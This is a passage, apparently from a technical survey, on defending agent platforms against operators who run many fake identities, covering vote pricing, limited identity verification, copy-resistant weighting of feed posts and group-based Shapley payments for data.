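Votes become more useful if each extra identifier costs something. Suppose the two options have equal chances of winning when tied, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance, up to a lead of 50. If A voted once against the other 40, it would have an 11% chance of winning. With 60 votes it would have a 70% chance. If winning is worth $1,000 to A, each extra vote is worth $10, so a cost of slightly more than $10 per identifier removes the incentive. Under majority voting, a single extra vote in a tied election would be worth $500. The drawback is that the platform sometimes chooses the less popular option. An option leading by 25 votes loses a quarter of the time.

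A platform can also check only some of the voters. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* shows that it can collect the votes first and then ask selected voters to prove that they are different people. In a majority vote where the losing side has n votes, the platform asks n + 1 voters from the winning side. If any of them don't respond, it removes their votes and starts again.

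In the market, A's side leads by 60 votes to 40, so the platform asks 41 of A's agents for proof. A can answer for only one of them. The platform removes the other 40, which leaves A with 20 votes and puts the other side ahead. It then asks 21 of the 40 independent voters for proof, and if they all respond, their side wins. The platform has removed the benefit of A's extra names without finding out which agents A runs.

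In general, the platform must check at least two votes from every group that might belong to one operator and help that operator. This requires some honest voters to identify themselves, and those who don't reply lose their votes. The method also depends on proof of distinctness that an operator cannot rent.

### Weighting rules that resist copies

In a news feed or a pool of comments, an operator can gain attention by repeating a message in many slightly different versions. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, describe a weighting rule that makes near-copies share their weight instead of each getting its own. It needs only a measure of distance between messages, and works as follows:

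1. Choose a distance and link all messages that are at least that close.
2. Treat messages that are linked to each other and to exactly the same others as one group.
3. Give every group equal weight, divided equally among its members.
4. Repeat this for every distance from zero up to a limit, α, and average the weights.

Averaging over many distances avoids relying on a single threshold to decide whether two messages are copies. In a simulated feed of 26 posts, an attacker added 20 variants of one post. When all posts had equal weight, the campaign took up nearly half of the feed. Under the new rule, it took up about as much as a few independent posts would.

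Berriaud and colleagues also prove a limit on an attacker's total weight that depends on how far apart the copies are, not on how many there are. The limit is too loose to be of much practical use. For a feed of 26 posts and copies spread over a twentieth of α, it is more than 67 times the whole feed. The simulations are better evidence that the rule works, but they use points on a plane rather than real posts.

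The rule also reduces the weight of independent users who agree, as it did for six similar posts in the simulated feed. If A's 60 agents all posted one opinion in the market and the other 40 operators all posted the opposite one in similar words, the rule would give each opinion about half the weight. That is more than the 40% the other operators would get if every agent counted equally, but far less than the 40 out of 41 votes they would get if every operator counted once.

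An attacker can also place its messages just far enough apart to count as unrelated. The result depends on the chosen distance, which Berriaud and colleagues leave to the platform. The rule is also unsuitable for counting evidence, because Bara proved that the content of reports cannot reliably show whether they have a common source. It would give too little weight to independent reports that happen to match and too much to disguised copies.

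### Paying groups instead of names

When agents sell data or services, extra names can also bring in extra money. The Shapley value, a common standard for fair payment, pays each participant the average amount it adds when participants join in a random order. Burnat and Davidson show how an operator can exploit it. Two providers own data that are worth $1 together and nothing separately, so each receives 50 cents. If one provider splits its data between two names, and all three parts are needed, each name receives a third of the dollar, and the provider with two names gets about 67 cents.

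This example proves that exact Shapley payments to names cannot be false-name-proof. Burnat and Davidson instead group the names that seem to belong together, calculate Shapley values for the groups, keep one version of any duplicated data, and divide each group's payment among its members. In their main simulation, a provider who submitted duplicates under extra names received 1.74 times its honest payment with the ordinary method and 0.96 times with the new one.

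The grouping used evidence about the data, such as similar content or a common source, so it did not stop a provider from gaining by dividing its data among three names without copying any. That provider received 1.61 times its honest payment, compared with 1.60 under the ordinary method. Only grouping by the true owners reduced this to 1.00, so a market still needs evidence about accounts, such as ownership or payment records.

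A badly chosen similarity threshold can create a new problem. On the STL-10 image dataset, an attacker gained nothing from near-copies under the ordinary method. With a much too loose threshold, the new method doubled the attacker's payment because it grouped the attacker's names with those of honest providers. Honest providers also lose some privacy under payment by group, since they have to reveal where their data came from, and those wrongly grouped with others are paid too little.
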